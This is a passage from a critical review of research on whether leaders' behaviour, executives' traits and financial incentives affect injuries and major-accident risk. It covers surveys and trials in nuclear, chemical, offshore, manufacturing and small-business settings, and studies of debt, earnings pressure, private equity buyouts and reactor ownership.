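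Sorensen thought the chemical industry had better evidence. However, the main survey he described there, of ten plants owned by one company, relied on accidents that workers reported themselves. So did a survey at Sellafield, a British nuclear reprocessing site, in which 16 of 19 attitudes to safety correlated significantly with accidents. Neither survey compared attitudes with independent plant records.

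His other doubt also applies to the later work. Some specialists wanted more proof that scrams and similar events predict the accidents people fear. The findings can depend on which measure researchers use in place of accidents. In research for the NRC in the 1980s, plants with more layers of management had more equipment failures but complied better with regulations, so a researcher who looked only at compliance would have concluded that more layers were better.

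### Chemical sites and offshore platforms

In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) made a similar comparison at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer that handled hazardous chemicals. They matched a 2007 survey of 7,728 employees with the company's records of spills, releases, fires, explosions and property damage from the year before and the year after.

One of their twelve statements, that site management focuses on process safety in audits and inspections, had almost no correlation with any type of incident in either year (-0.05 to 0.07). The results were similar for a statement that operators have the power to shut equipment down when a safety device fails. But sites whose workers reported good housekeeping had fewer small fires and explosions in the following year (-0.44) and fewer of the more serious spills and releases (-0.42). Prompt correction of safety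 problems had weaker correlations with the same outcomes (-0.34 and -0.29).

Payne and colleagues suggest that some statements failed because nearly everyone at this well-run company agreed with them. That doesn't fit the statement about management's focus very well, since its average varied more between sites than the average for housekeeping. A simpler explanation is that workers can see whether a site is tidy and whether someone has mended a faulty valve, but have to guess what managers care about in an audit. Housekeeping and repairs also depend on money and staff, so the results are compatible with leadership commitment having an effect. They are a reason to ask workers what managers get done before asking about managers' priorities.

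Even this finding is tentative. The study reports 288 correlations, of which 15 were significant, and about 14 would be expected to be significant by chance. The result is more believable because 14 of the 15 involve housekeeping or prompt correction, although some types of incident are related, so a single chance result could appear as several correlations. The worst category of incident, which included property damage above $150,000, was too rare to analyse.

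Among offshore studies, *Safety climate and hydrocarbon leaks* (2011) comes closest to measuring the events that precede a disaster. It covers 2,188 workers on 28 installations of an oil and gas company. Installations with worse safety climate scores had more leaks of oil or gas over the next 12 months. The scores covered safety climate as a whole, so the result cannot be attributed to management in particular.

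The best-known offshore study is older and much smaller. Mearns, Whitaker and Flin (2003), in *Safety climate, safety management practice and safety performance in offshore environments*, surveyed 13 installations in two years, with 682 and 806 respondents. Some climate scales were associated with official accident statistics, and some with the share of respondents who said they had been in an accident in the past year. Installations whose senior managers described more proficient safety practices tended to have fewer accidents. However, Morrow and colleagues point out that the correlations between installations' climate scores and their accident rates were not statistically significant.

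That result was very likely with 13 sites. If the true correlation were -0.30, a study of that size would have about a one in six chance of detecting it, compared with about two in three for a study of 63 sites. Mearns and colleagues therefore provide little evidence for or against the leadership claim. They also measured accidents to people rather than system failures.

Norway has the data for larger studies. According to Vinnem, Hestad and colleagues (2010), in *Analysis of root causes of major hazard precursors (hydrocarbon leaks)*, companies there have since 1996 reported events that could lead to a major accident, and since 2002 the authorities have also had results from a questionnaire to everyone who works offshore. *Beyond the numbers*, a field study of why climate scores worsened after oil prices fell in 2014, cites earlier research showing a moderate link between that questionnaire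 and safety performance in later years. With a moderate link across many installations, surveys can still miss trouble at particular ones, as one did at Norway's Snorre A platform. Other work with the Norwegian questionnaire, such as Mathisen, Tjora and colleagues' study of reorganisation and downsizing between 2007 and 2019, tracks workers' perceptions, not leaks.

Some recent research has gone back to self-reported outcomes. Naji, Isha and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed 371 Malaysian oil and gas workers and concluded that organisations with a well-developed safety culture had fewer incidents. However, they measured safety performance with nine more statements in the same questionnaire, not by counting incidents. One of these statements, "Those who act safely receive positive recognition", could as easily have measured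 culture.

Naji and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion about managers either. They list management commitment as a significant predictor, but its estimated effect was 0.065 with a standard error of 0.079, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimated effect of leadership was negative, meaning that workers who rated their senior managers as better safety leaders gave lower ratings of safety performance. Naji and colleagues suggest that managers may have pushed for output or sent mixed messages, but they can't check this with a single questionnaire. The study provides no evidence that leadership prevents leaks or explosions.

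Even if good ratings lead to safer operation, plants still need to know how to achieve them. Branch and Olson's (2011) *Review of the Literature Pertinent to the Evaluation of Safety Culture Interventions*, written for the NRC, found no simple method. They report that deliberate attempts to change an organisation's culture frequently fail, and that some of the most powerful parts of a culture are assumptions its members cannot reliably describe. A plant could therefore improve its survey score without changing those assumptions.

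## Trials that tried to change leaders' behaviour

Surveys can only compare leaders as they are, but in a trial, researchers get some leaders to act differently, leave others alone, and compare what happens to the people who work for them. If injuries then fall among workers whose leaders were asked to change, reverse causation cannot explain this on its own, because the researchers chose those leaders before counting the injuries.

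Trials also need a control group of leaders who carry on as usual, because companies may well call in safety researchers after a bad year, and the next year tends to be more ordinary whatever anyone does. A control group in the same company shows how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. If the researchers also assign leaders at random, lasting differences between the groups, such as old machinery, tend to even out, although they may not do so very well with a dozen crews on each side.

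### Feedback on what supervisors talk about

*Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) tested a simple way of changing supervisors' habits. Researchers repeatedly interviewed workers about their exchanges with their supervisor and told each supervisor every week how often safety came up. Section managers, one level higher, received the same figures and used them to tell supervisors that safety had high priority. The managers also learned to conduct the interviews, so that supervisors would still get occasional feedback after the researchers left.

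*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) reports a trial in a metal-processing plant that compared 18 work groups whose supervisors received feedback with 18 control groups. In the feedback groups, the share of exchanges that concerned safety soon rose from 9% to an average of 58%. Minor injuries fell significantly, more workers used earplugs and safety climate scores improved, while the control groups did not change. The improvements lasted after the weekly feedback ended.

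This trial is stronger evidence that leaders' behaviour can affect injuries than any correlation in the surveys. The injury count is less reliable, because workers may have become less willing to report a cut to a supervisor who had suddenly taken an interest in safety. Reduced reporting would not explain the change in earplug use, though. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of section managers pressing supervisors to improve.

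Zohar and Luria explain why a few remarks from a supervisor might matter. Working unsafely is usually quicker or more comfortable, and an injury is unlikely on any given day. Workers who take a shortcut a hundred times without harm learn that it is worthwhile. A supervisor who notices and comments gives them an immediate reason to work safely.

### The method in other workplaces

In their 2003 study, Zohar and Luria used the method at an oil refinery and two food companies. Observers visited each work group twice a week, used a short checklist to record unsafe acts, and collected forms on which workers noted what they had discussed with their supervisor in the past two hours. Supervisors received feedback every two weeks for three months, and the observers continued their observations for another four months. The table gives approximate averages and lists the refinery's refining and canning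 sections separately.

| Workplace | Exchanges about safety, before | Exchanges about safety, end of follow-up | Unsafe behaviour, before | Unsafe behaviour, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refining | 35% | 70% | 20% | near zero |
| Canning and distribution of oil | 25% | 65% | 30% | near zero |
| Baked goods | 54% | 68% | 16% | near zero |
| Milk products | 15% | nearly 50% | none given | nearly 30% |

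These are large changes, but the study had no control group. Zohar and Luria report correlations of -0.57 to -0.91 between safety talk and the various unsafe acts, but any two measures will correlate strongly if one rises and the other falls over the same nine months, whatever the reason. The supervisors also knew that the researchers were measuring them.

The method worked less well at the milk plant. Workers who pushed carts or drove forklifts were supposed to shut each door behind them, which meant stopping twice at every doorway, and many jammed the doors open instead. By the end, the rate for this behaviour was still about 40%, the worst on the checklist. Zohar and Luria think it improved least because closing the doors took the most time and effort. If so, a supervisor's attention can more easily get workers to accept a small inconvenience than a real loss of output, and the difficult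 decisions in high-hazard industries usually involve lost output.

In the baked goods plant, supervisors already raised safety in 54% of exchanges before the feedback began. A multinational known for its emphasis on safety had recently become the majority shareholder and had been pressing the plant to improve. Zohar and Luria think this probably explains the high starting figure. This hints that pressure from the top can change supervisors' habits, but nobody measured those habits before the takeover.

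EU-OSHA's *Improving Construction Site Safety Through Safety Communication of Foremen* describes how Pete Kines and colleagues later tried the method on Danish building sites. Four foremen had eight coaching sessions over 16 weeks, while three others carried on as before, as controls. Researchers interviewed workers every week and, on each round of a site, made at least 100 observations of whether items such as ladders, railings and walkways met the safety requirements.

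At the start, workers recalled discussing safety in only 6 to 16% of their exchanges with foremen. Over the study, the proportion of correct observations rose by 7% in one coached group and 12% in the other, with no significant trend in the control groups. Railings and coverings, which prevent falls on building sites, improved by 84%.

The results for the steps between coaching and safer sites were less consistent. Safety talk increased significantly in only one of the two coached groups, although the sites became safer in both. Safety climate improved in only one group, and on only one of seven dimensions. Something other than the conversations may have helped, such as foremen fixing railings because they knew someone was checking. The result is also a reason not to judge an intervention by climate scores, since the physical hazards improved more clearly than the scores did. The trial covered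 only five crews, so EU-OSHA goes much too far in concluding that better communication between management and workers "will always improve safety at any given workplace".

### A randomised trial with outside inspectors

Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, used a random number generator to assign 26 supervisors to a feedback group or a control group, with 13 in each. Their 26 teams had 364 production workers in total, at a company that builds large metal structures. One supervisor who was about to retire refused to take part, so the researchers swapped him with another.

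Students phoned seven to nine workers from each team at random times and asked how much importance the supervisor had seemed to place on safety, speed and teamwork in their last exchange. Supervisors in the feedback group then saw their average scores as a bar graph and set a goal for each bar. They did this in two sessions of 30 to 45 minutes, six weeks apart. The graduate students who ran the sessions had about an hour's training. Workers completed questionnaires before and after the 12-week programme, 28 weeks apart.

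The last column of the table shows how much more the feedback teams changed than the control teams. The figures for supervisors' messages come from the two rounds of phone calls, and the rest come from measurements taken before and after the programme.

| Measure and scale | Feedback teams | Control teams | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety to the supervisor (1 to 3) | 1.84 to 2.78 | 1.68 to 1.89 | +0.73 |
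| Importance of speed to the supervisor (1 to 3) | 2.27 to 1.41 | 2.38 to 2.32 | -0.80 |
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32 to 3.93 | 3.19 to 3.29 | +0.51 |
| Safety behaviour, self-reported (1 to 5) | 2.81 to 3.20 | 2.75 to 2.93 | +0.21 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75 to 2.37 | 2.73 to 2.64 | -0.29 |
| Safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 to 7.79 | 6.23 to 6.09 | +1.92 |

The audit result is the most convincing. Two outside safety consultants scored how well each team controlled hazards such as fire, electricity and dangerous materials, without knowing the purpose of the study or which teams were in which group. The other measures depend on workers, who knew that the project was meant to make supervisors give safety more importance, and some may have answered accordingly.

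One set of figures in the article looks wrong, because the supervisors' average score for teamwork messages starts at 0.77 on a scale whose lowest value is 1. This does not affect the audit, but it is a reason to treat the phone results with some care.

Supervisors who received feedback also seemed to care much less about speed, and their workers reported a lighter workload. The programme may therefore have worked partly by reducing production pressure. Zohar and Polachek did not measure output, so they cannot say whether it fell. In the 2003 study, however, senior managers received productivity data showing no loss.

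Zohar and Polachek did not count injuries either. They had planned to measure everything again a year later, but the company changed owners and they had to cancel. Their only evidence that the effects lasted comes from casual conversations with some of the participants.

As in Zohar's survey of 53 work groups, all the teams in this trial, 26 in total, had the same senior managers. These managers backed the project, and one of them, the head of manufacturing, called the opening meeting to announce it. Senior managers also backed Zohar and Luria's project and received regular results. The trials therefore don't show what supervisors could achieve without support from above.

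### Programmes for owners and senior managers

RAND's *The Role of Leadership and Governance in Occupational Safety and Health* concludes that senior managers can improve safety, but few trials have tried to change their behaviour. Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, note that earlier interventions concentrated on how supervisors dealt with employees. Their experiment in five health care organisations also involved senior management, and safety climate and behaviour scores ended up higher than in the control groups. The intervention combined several measures, so the experiment cannot show how much the senior managers contributed.

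In *Small + Safe + Well*, Schwatka, Dally and colleagues (2022) recruited businesses in Colorado with fewer than 500 employees and offered a leadership programme to the owner or another senior leader, along with one colleague. The leaders saw how their own employees had rated the company, and the ratings often surprised them. In a six-hour training session they set three goals, one for company policy, one for how employees saw health and safety, and one for their own health. Over the next three months they could have up to three coaching sessions and track their goals online, with an optional penalty for failure. Both the trained and the control businesses took part in an ordinary mentoring scheme, but the control businesses received nothing else.

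A year after the first survey, Schwatka and colleagues found no benefit from the programme. Scores for health and safety policies rose by 16 points out of 97 in the trained businesses and by 19 in the others. Employees' ratings of safety leadership, on a scale of 1 to 5, fell by about 0.2 in the trained businesses and rose by about 0.1 in the others. Ratings of safety climate rose in both groups. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

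The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because most of the participants dropped out. Only 36 of the 97 businesses remained in the analysis, and only 250 of the 2,785 employees who answered the first survey. The researchers had calculated that they would need 128 businesses to detect a 10-point improvement in policies. The confidence interval for the change in the trained businesses' policy score ran from -48 to 80, so the result is compatible with either a large decline or a large improvement.

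The random assignment broke down as well. Some leaders who had places on the programme postponed it or never came, and the researchers counted their businesses as controls. CLEAR's *Small + Safe + Well*, a review of the trial for the US Department of Labor, rates its causal evidence as low because of this and the dropout. It reports that the researchers assigned 66 businesses to early training, but only 12 of those appear in the final analysis as trained. This sorting should have made the programme look better, since leaders who make time for a day of safety training are probably more committed than those who do not, but the trained businesses did no better.

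Schwatka and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. It was hard to get leaders to attend the training, and bad weather, illness and urgent business kept some away. The final survey came six months after the training on average, and only five days after it for some businesses, but many leaders had set goals that would take longer to carry out. The businesses that stayed in the study were larger and had better policies at the start than those that left. In *10 Lessons Learned From a Multi-Year Total Worker Health Study* (2022), members of the same team add that the pandemic disrupted the last training groups.

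In a separate evaluation, the 60 leaders who completed the programme reported that their leadership practices had improved by about 10% on average, though many also reported more stress at work. If they were right, the change was too small or too recent for employees to notice, or it happened where employees could not see it. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* reports a similar drop for safety training in general, from an effect of 0.61 on whether people apply what they have learned to 0.26 on overall safety indicators.

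An earlier survey from the Colorado project was much more encouraging. Schwatka, Dally and colleagues (2020), in *Total Worker Health Leadership and Business Strategies*, analysed answers from 1,271 workers in 53 of the businesses. Workers who rated their leaders as more committed to safety also reported a better safety climate, and once the researchers accounted for these ratings, a company's formal policies were no longer related to climate. This is weaker support for a leadership programme than it appears, because the questions about leadership and climate were close in meaning and the same people answered both on the same form. The trial was too weak to refute the survey, but it does show that it is difficult to turn a strong correlation into a programme that works.

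A much larger trial has since had a better result. In *Collaboration, Workplace Practice Adoption, and Performance*, Brahm et al. (2026) describe a randomised trial that they ran with ACHS, a Chilean safety insurer, in 12,761 small and medium-sized firms. They encouraged owners or managers and their workers to collaborate on safety. Safety training increased, and accidents became less frequent and less severe. Brahm et al. argue that, without collaboration, managers will not invest in safety if they expect workers to use the new rules as an excuse to do less, and workers have little reason to make an effort if managers do not invest.

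This is the best evidence so far that a programme involving the people who run a firm can reduce accidents. It does not isolate the effect of leadership, because the programme was also meant to change the workers' side. The owner of a small firm is also much closer to the workers than the chief executive of an oil company is, and may decide personally whether to buy a new machine guard.

### Routines, beliefs and major accidents

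In the successful trials, supervisors changed behaviour that other people could observe and count, mainly how often they raised safety and how much importance they gave it. None of the trials tried to change what a chief executive believed about the danger of a major accident. The closest was a one-day course for leaders in Canadian health care, which Schwatka et al. (2019) describe. Compared with a control group, the leaders who attended had better attitudes to safety and stronger intentions to promote it, and their employees reported an improvement in their leadership, but a leader can intend to promote safety without believing that a disaster is likely.

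The refinery in Zohar and Luria's study suggests that executives' belief in the seriousness of hazards may not be enough to make work safe. It stood near a large oil storage farm and several chemical plants, so a fire could have been catastrophic, and they describe top management as "keenly aware of the hazards". Yet before the feedback began, about a fifth of the observed behaviour in the refining section was unsafe, including failures to ground electrical equipment and to use spark-free tools. Management had already tried programmes aimed at workers, without lasting success. The refinery seems to have lacked a routine that made supervisors responsible for correcting the problem. This is one refinery in a study without controls, and nobody measured how worried the managers were, but it is the only case in these trials where executives' beliefs can be compared with how people worked.

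Of the trials' measures, the refinery's checklist also comes closest to process safety, because a spark near flammable vapour can start an explosion. Most of the other outcomes concern personal safety. Zohar and Polachek excluded from their audit any hazard that depended on senior management, so that they could judge supervisors fairly. The audit therefore left out the hazards that an executive would have the most power over.

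Leaders may prevent more injuries by funding engineering controls than by changing how they talk about safety. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies published up to 2015. Interventions that used feedback or leadership training to improve safety communication had modest effects over short periods. Engineering controls, such as machine guards or the removal of a hazardous substance, did more to reduce injuries, especially when nobody had to decide to use them. Senior managers in large companies often decide whether to pay for such controls, but the feedback trials were not designed to test the effect of their budgets.

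A trial that counted major accidents would have to be enormous. If each plant had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident every year, and better leadership halved that risk, researchers would need about 50,000 plant-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would mean following 5,000 well-led plants and 5,000 ordinary ones for ten years. Morrow and colleagues' survey covered 63 nuclear sites, nearly every one operating in the United States.

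## Company records on chief executives, money and injuries

Few trials have involved the chief executives of large companies, so most of the evidence about these executives comes from comparing companies' records. In 2026 RAND reviewed this research for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity. The reviewers screened 1,061 studies and kept 80 that concerned senior managers. Only one was a randomised trial, the Colorado study in which Schwatka and colleagues found no benefit. Another 36 were large or multi-site comparisons, 27 were small studies, ten were mostly descriptive and six were literature reviews.

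RAND concludes that senior managers can improve safety, but cautions that most of the evidence is correlational and can't firmly establish cause and effect. The reviewers did not fully assess the quality of each study, so the strongest ones need a closer look.

### Chief executives' traits and their companies' injuries

Most of the large studies use US injury records. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) explain in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that federal agencies collect logs of reportable injuries from individual worksites. Researchers can then match each worksite to its parent company, and the company to its chief executive.

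*Better safe than sorry* (Qian, Balaji and colleagues, 2024) covered companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, from 2002 to 2011. It compared promotion-focused chief executives, who are most sensitive to gains, with prevention-focused ones, who are most sensitive to losses and harm. *Ruthless Exploiters or Ethical Guardians of the Workforce?* (Haga and colleagues, 2021) covered the same years and examined chief executives' power. *Are employees safer when the CEO looks greedy?* (O'Sullivan, Zolotoy and colleagues, 2024) examined how greedy chief executives appear to outsiders.

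Education News Canada (2026) describes a study of chief executives who had lived through natural disasters when young. The table also includes two studies, by Wu and colleagues (2023) and Zhang and colleagues (2025), as summarised by RAND. The percentages for Qian and colleagues and O'Sullivan and colleagues also come from RAND.

| Chief executives who | Safety record of their companies | Source |
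|---|---|---|
| Focus on gains | About 9% more injuries | Qian and colleagues |
| Focus on avoiding losses and harm | 16 to 18% fewer injuries | Qian and colleagues |
| Founded or own the company | More injuries and illnesses | Haga and colleagues |
| Hold strong formal power in the company | Fewer injuries and illnesses | Haga and colleagues |
| Have more of their pay deferred | Fewer injuries and illnesses | Wu and colleagues |
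| Have worked in several industries | 12.7% fewer injuries and illnesses | Zhang and colleagues |
| Appear greedier (75th percentile against 25th) | 9.5% fewer safety failures | O'Sullivan and colleagues |
| Lived through a natural disaster when young | Almost 24% fewer injuries | Education News Canada |

These differences are large enough to matter, but the samples are smaller than they look. RAND describes Haga and colleagues' 31,924 observations as one per firm per year, but each covers one worksite in one year. A retailer with 40 warehouses therefore adds 40 observations a year but only one chief executive. RAND also reports almost 15,000 firm-years for Qian and colleagues. These are probably worksite-years too, because 500 companies could supply only about 5,000 firm-years in ten years.

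### What the traits have to do with belief

None of these studies measured how likely chief executives thought a serious accident was. Researchers usually infer promotion and prevention focus from letters to shareholders, by counting words about achievement and words about avoidance. Staff often help to write these letters. The losses discussed in them are mostly financial, so a chief executive who worries about debt could count as prevention-focused without having thought about the risk of an explosion.

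Qian and colleagues attribute their result to workload, arguing that promotion-focused chief executives push employees harder. They also found that prevention focus had less influence on injuries after stock analysts downgraded the company. They argue that prevention-focused chief executives then become more concerned about failing their shareholders.

Chief executives' power is even less related to their beliefs. It determines how far they can impose their views, whatever they are. RAND describes structural power as authority that comes from the board and the company's hierarchy, not from owning shares. Haga and colleagues reason that chief executives benefit personally from low injury rates, and that powerful ones are better at getting employees to take safety seriously.

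Companies led by founders or owners had more injuries, which is relevant to AI companies that founders control. But founder-led companies tend to be younger and to grow faster, and Cohn and Wardlaw point out that fast growth can itself raise injury rates, because new workers lack experience and existing ones have too much to do. The difference may therefore be due more to the companies' age and growth than to their founders.

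According to RAND, O'Sullivan and colleagues measured greed using public and financial indicators. They suggest that chief executives who look greedy know outsiders will judge them harshly after an accident, so they take more care to avoid one. In support, they found a weaker link between greed and safety where the chief executive was insulated from outsiders' reactions. If they are right, some chief executives protect workers because they fear blame, and safety may not always depend on leaders who care.

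Three other traits are more closely related to beliefs about danger. One is overconfidence, which means overestimating one's control or underestimating risks. RAND reports more injuries at companies with overconfident chief executives. However, researchers often infer overconfidence from executives' reluctance to cash in valuable stock options, which mainly shows optimism about the share price.

The disaster study used county records to identify chief executives who had been exposed to a natural disaster at a formative age. In Claims Journal (2026), the researchers suggest that this experience fosters empathy and a sense of responsibility for others. It might well also teach people to expect disasters. Either effect might lead a chief executive to buy better machine guards, so injury records cannot show which explanation is right.

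Fruhen and colleagues (2016) interviewed 27 senior managers in the energy industry to study "chronic unease", a persistent worry about risk. RAND reports that uneasy managers questioned assumptions, looked for more information and refused to compromise on safety. However, the managers were describing their own behaviour, and the interviews can't show whether their plants had fewer accidents.

Boards also choose chief executives to suit the company's plans. A company that plans to expand quickly may hire someone focused on growth, and the expansion may cause injuries whoever is in charge. The disaster study controlled for company size, industry, financial pressure and union strength, but no set of controls can cover everything a board considers. A stronger test would be to follow the same worksites through an unplanned change of chief executive, such as one caused by a sudden death.

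Nearly all of these studies count ordinary injuries. One exception in RAND's review, a study of airlines, found fewer accidents at those with younger directors. Directors' ages are easy to look up, but they are weak evidence of what directors think about the risk of a crash.

### Debt and cash

Differences in companies' finances could explain differences in safety even if their executives hold the same beliefs. Maintenance, training and supervision cost money now, while their safety benefits come slowly and are hard to measure, so a company short of cash may cut them early.

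Cohn and Wardlaw tested this with US injury records from 2002 to 2009. They first compared each worksite with itself in different years, which removes lasting differences between worksites, such as the kind of work done there. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, injuries the next year were higher by 5.6% of the average rate. Injuries that led to at least one missed day of work rose by 6.5%. Debt in the two previous years predicted injuries, but debt in the same year or in later years did not, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt.

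Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the same comparison of each worksite with itself over time showed no such link.

They therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety. These were a temporary US tax break in 2004 on bringing foreign profits home, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in oil prices. For each event, they compared the change in injuries at affected companies with the change at similar unaffected companies, a method known as difference-in-differences. Their estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would lower a company's injury rate by 8.4 to 11.9%, relative to the average.

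These three events provide better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of traits do. Each event affected different companies, so a hidden factor would have to produce similar results three times by coincidence. A tax break is also unlikely to change anyone's opinion of how dangerous a machine is.

A boom can make work more dangerous, even at a company with plenty of money. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied how changes in world metal prices affected safety at US metal mines. Higher prices led to substantially more injuries and more breaches of safety rules. Injuries fell when a price change only added to a mine's cash flow. Extra cash makes precautions easier to afford, but a high metal price also makes each hour of lost production more expensive, and in these mines the second effect was usually stronger.

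*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that injuries and illnesses rise after a company breaks the terms of a loan, which gives its creditors more say over how it operates. The paper's explanation is that creditors push the company to cut costs.

Some evidence suggests that a company's finances affect major accidents too. Cohn and Wardlaw cite earlier research in which airlines with lower operating margins were more likely to have serious accidents, and another study in which Chinese coal mining companies with more debt had more deaths. But they also cite a study in which companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Its sample was small, and they note that a company can cut safety spending in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking a rule.

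### Earnings targets and investors

Stock analysts publish forecasts of companies' earnings, and a company that misses the forecast by a cent can lose a large part of its market value. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used these forecasts to identify managers who were probably under pressure. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, they compared companies that had met or just beaten the forecast with companies that had missed it or beaten it by more than two cents, using over 35,000 yearly worksite records from 868 firms.

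Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies that had met or just beaten the forecast than at companies that had missed it or beaten it by more. This suggests that the difference doesn't arise simply because struggling companies are more dangerous, since the companies that missed their forecasts would then have had the highest rates.

The extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. In a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Caskey and Ozel report that the link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with large government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Production pressure therefore seems to lead to fewer injuries when companies face greater consequences for them.

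Caskey and Ozel did not assign earnings pressure at random, so general carelessness among executives who stretch to meet forecasts could explain some of the injuries. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers talk more about safety on earnings calls. Scrutiny from analysts may therefore improve safety, even though pressure to meet their targets can harm it.

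### When profit-seeking owners take over

Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after private equity firms bought publicly traded US companies. The Terry College of Business, in *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*, puts the fall at 11 to 15%. The researchers compared these companies with others of similar size in the same industry, according to ILPA (2017), an association of private equity investors. Injury rates were falling generally, but they fell faster after a buyout. Private equity firms buy companies in order to sell them at a profit, so these results suggest that the pursuit of profit does not always harm safety.

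Cohn and colleagues also found fewer official safety violations after buyouts, which suggests that recorded injuries did not fall only because workers who feared for their jobs stopped reporting them. Outsourcing of dangerous jobs also seems an unlikely explanation, because job cuts were concentrated at worksites where the risk of injury was relatively low.

The result is surprising given Cohn and Wardlaw's findings on debt, because private equity firms usually borrow heavily to buy companies. One explanation is that a buyout frees a public company from stock market pressure for short-term results. Cohn and colleagues drew this link in a 2018 draft, which reported that injuries fell after buyouts of public companies but not of companies that were already private. Consistent with this, Gilje and Wittry (2022) found in *Is Public Equity Deadly?* that coal mine safety deteriorated under the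 ownership of publicly traded companies, mainly at mines where productivity rose most.

These owners all wanted profit, so the difference may lie in how soon they needed it. Cohn and colleagues found that the companies with larger drops in injuries were more likely to return to the stock market later, which suggests that private equity firms gained from making them safer.

The ownership study most relevant to process safety is about nuclear power. After the US electricity market changed in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to companies that competed on price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold and those that were not, and found that safety improved after the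 sales.

Hausman wrote on a London School of Economics blog that the improvements included fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less radiation exposure for employees and fewer initiating events, which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Other researchers had found that generation at these plants rose by 10 percentage points after the sales. Hausman thinks both changes happened because a running reactor was very profitable in a competitive market. Every day of shutdown was expensive, so the new owners had good reason to maintain the equipment.

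The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of initiating events after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. They found much smaller effects, which were no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The two sides disagree about whether the sales made the reactors safer, but neither found that the sales made the reactors more dangerous.

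Hausman qualifies this explanation, since the risk of a catastrophe cannot be measured directly and an owner with limited liability would not pay the full cost of one. The explanation also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without that threat, a worn part would cost the owner nothing until it failed. An owner who expected to close the plant soon might also skip repairs, since there would be little future profit to protect.

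### Paying executives for safety

RAND reports that Haga and colleagues found fewer recorded injuries where companies tied the chief executive's pay to injury measures. This finding needs checking before anyone relies on it, because the study's abstract covers only the effects of power. RAND also cites research linking pay schemes that rewarded performance in general to higher injury rates.

A bonus for a low injury rate rewards an executive equally for preventing an injury and for keeping it out of the records. Suppose a company has 100 injuries a year and records 60 of them. If supervisors learn that head office dislikes bad numbers, they may record only 50, even if the executive never asks anyone to hide anything. The official rate then falls by 17%, as large a change as most of the effects in the research on chief executives, although just as many people are injured. In *It starts at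 the top*, Fahy, Maistrello and Singh, who worked on the RAND review, warn that such bonuses may reduce reporting without reducing the number of incidents.

Even with honest reporting, an executive in a high-hazard industry could collect the bonus every year while pipes corrode. A company could instead reward prompt inspections and repairs, but managers might then postpone the due dates. Targets can also stop motivating people after they reach them. RAND describes a modelling study in which executives worked towards a higher level of safety management and then stopped paying attention to it, and performance declined.

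Deferred pay, meaning pensions and other money that chief executives receive years later, avoids some of these problems. Executives can lose this money if the company fails, so they have a reason to avoid large liabilities, and hiding an injury does not protect the money. Wu and colleagues studied more than 30,000 yearly observations of US firms and found that deferred pay was associated with fewer injuries. The link was stronger at companies with government contracts. This is only a correlation, and stable, well-run companies may be more likely to offer generous pensions.

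Laws can address the reporting problem by protecting workers from retaliation. In *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024) studied US states that stopped employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Injuries fell substantially, and the researchers attribute 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994 to this protection. Underreporting is unlikely to explain the fall, because the law made reporting safer and deaths are hard to hide. Employers had to respond to the law regardless of what their executives believed about danger.

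### Belief, incentives or both

A simplified calculation shows how belief and incentives combine. Suppose a company can save an amount S by skipping a precaution, and its chief executive thinks that this would raise the chance of a major accident by p. If the accident would cost the company L, skipping the precaution looks profitable whenever

S > p × L.

A chief executive's beliefs determine p, while markets, owners and the law determine S and L. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and the accident would cost the company $2 billion. A chief executive who thinks skipping the precaution adds a one in 1,000 risk of the accident expects to lose $2 million by skipping it, and so skips it. One who puts the added risk at one in 200 expects to lose $10 million, and so pays for the precaution. But if limited liability caps the company's loss at $500 million, the second chief executive's expected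 loss falls to $2.5 million, which gives them a financial reason to skip it too. Some would still pay because they care about the people who might die, but that reflects their values rather than their beliefs about the risk.

The evidence is stronger for incentives than for chief executives' beliefs. When tax rules, metal prices or employment law changed what companies stood to gain or lose, injuries changed too. The studies of chief executives suggest that individuals also matter, but they can't separate the effect of beliefs about danger from the effects of empathy, fear of blame or the kind of company that hires such a person. No large study has measured belief directly, so it may still be important.

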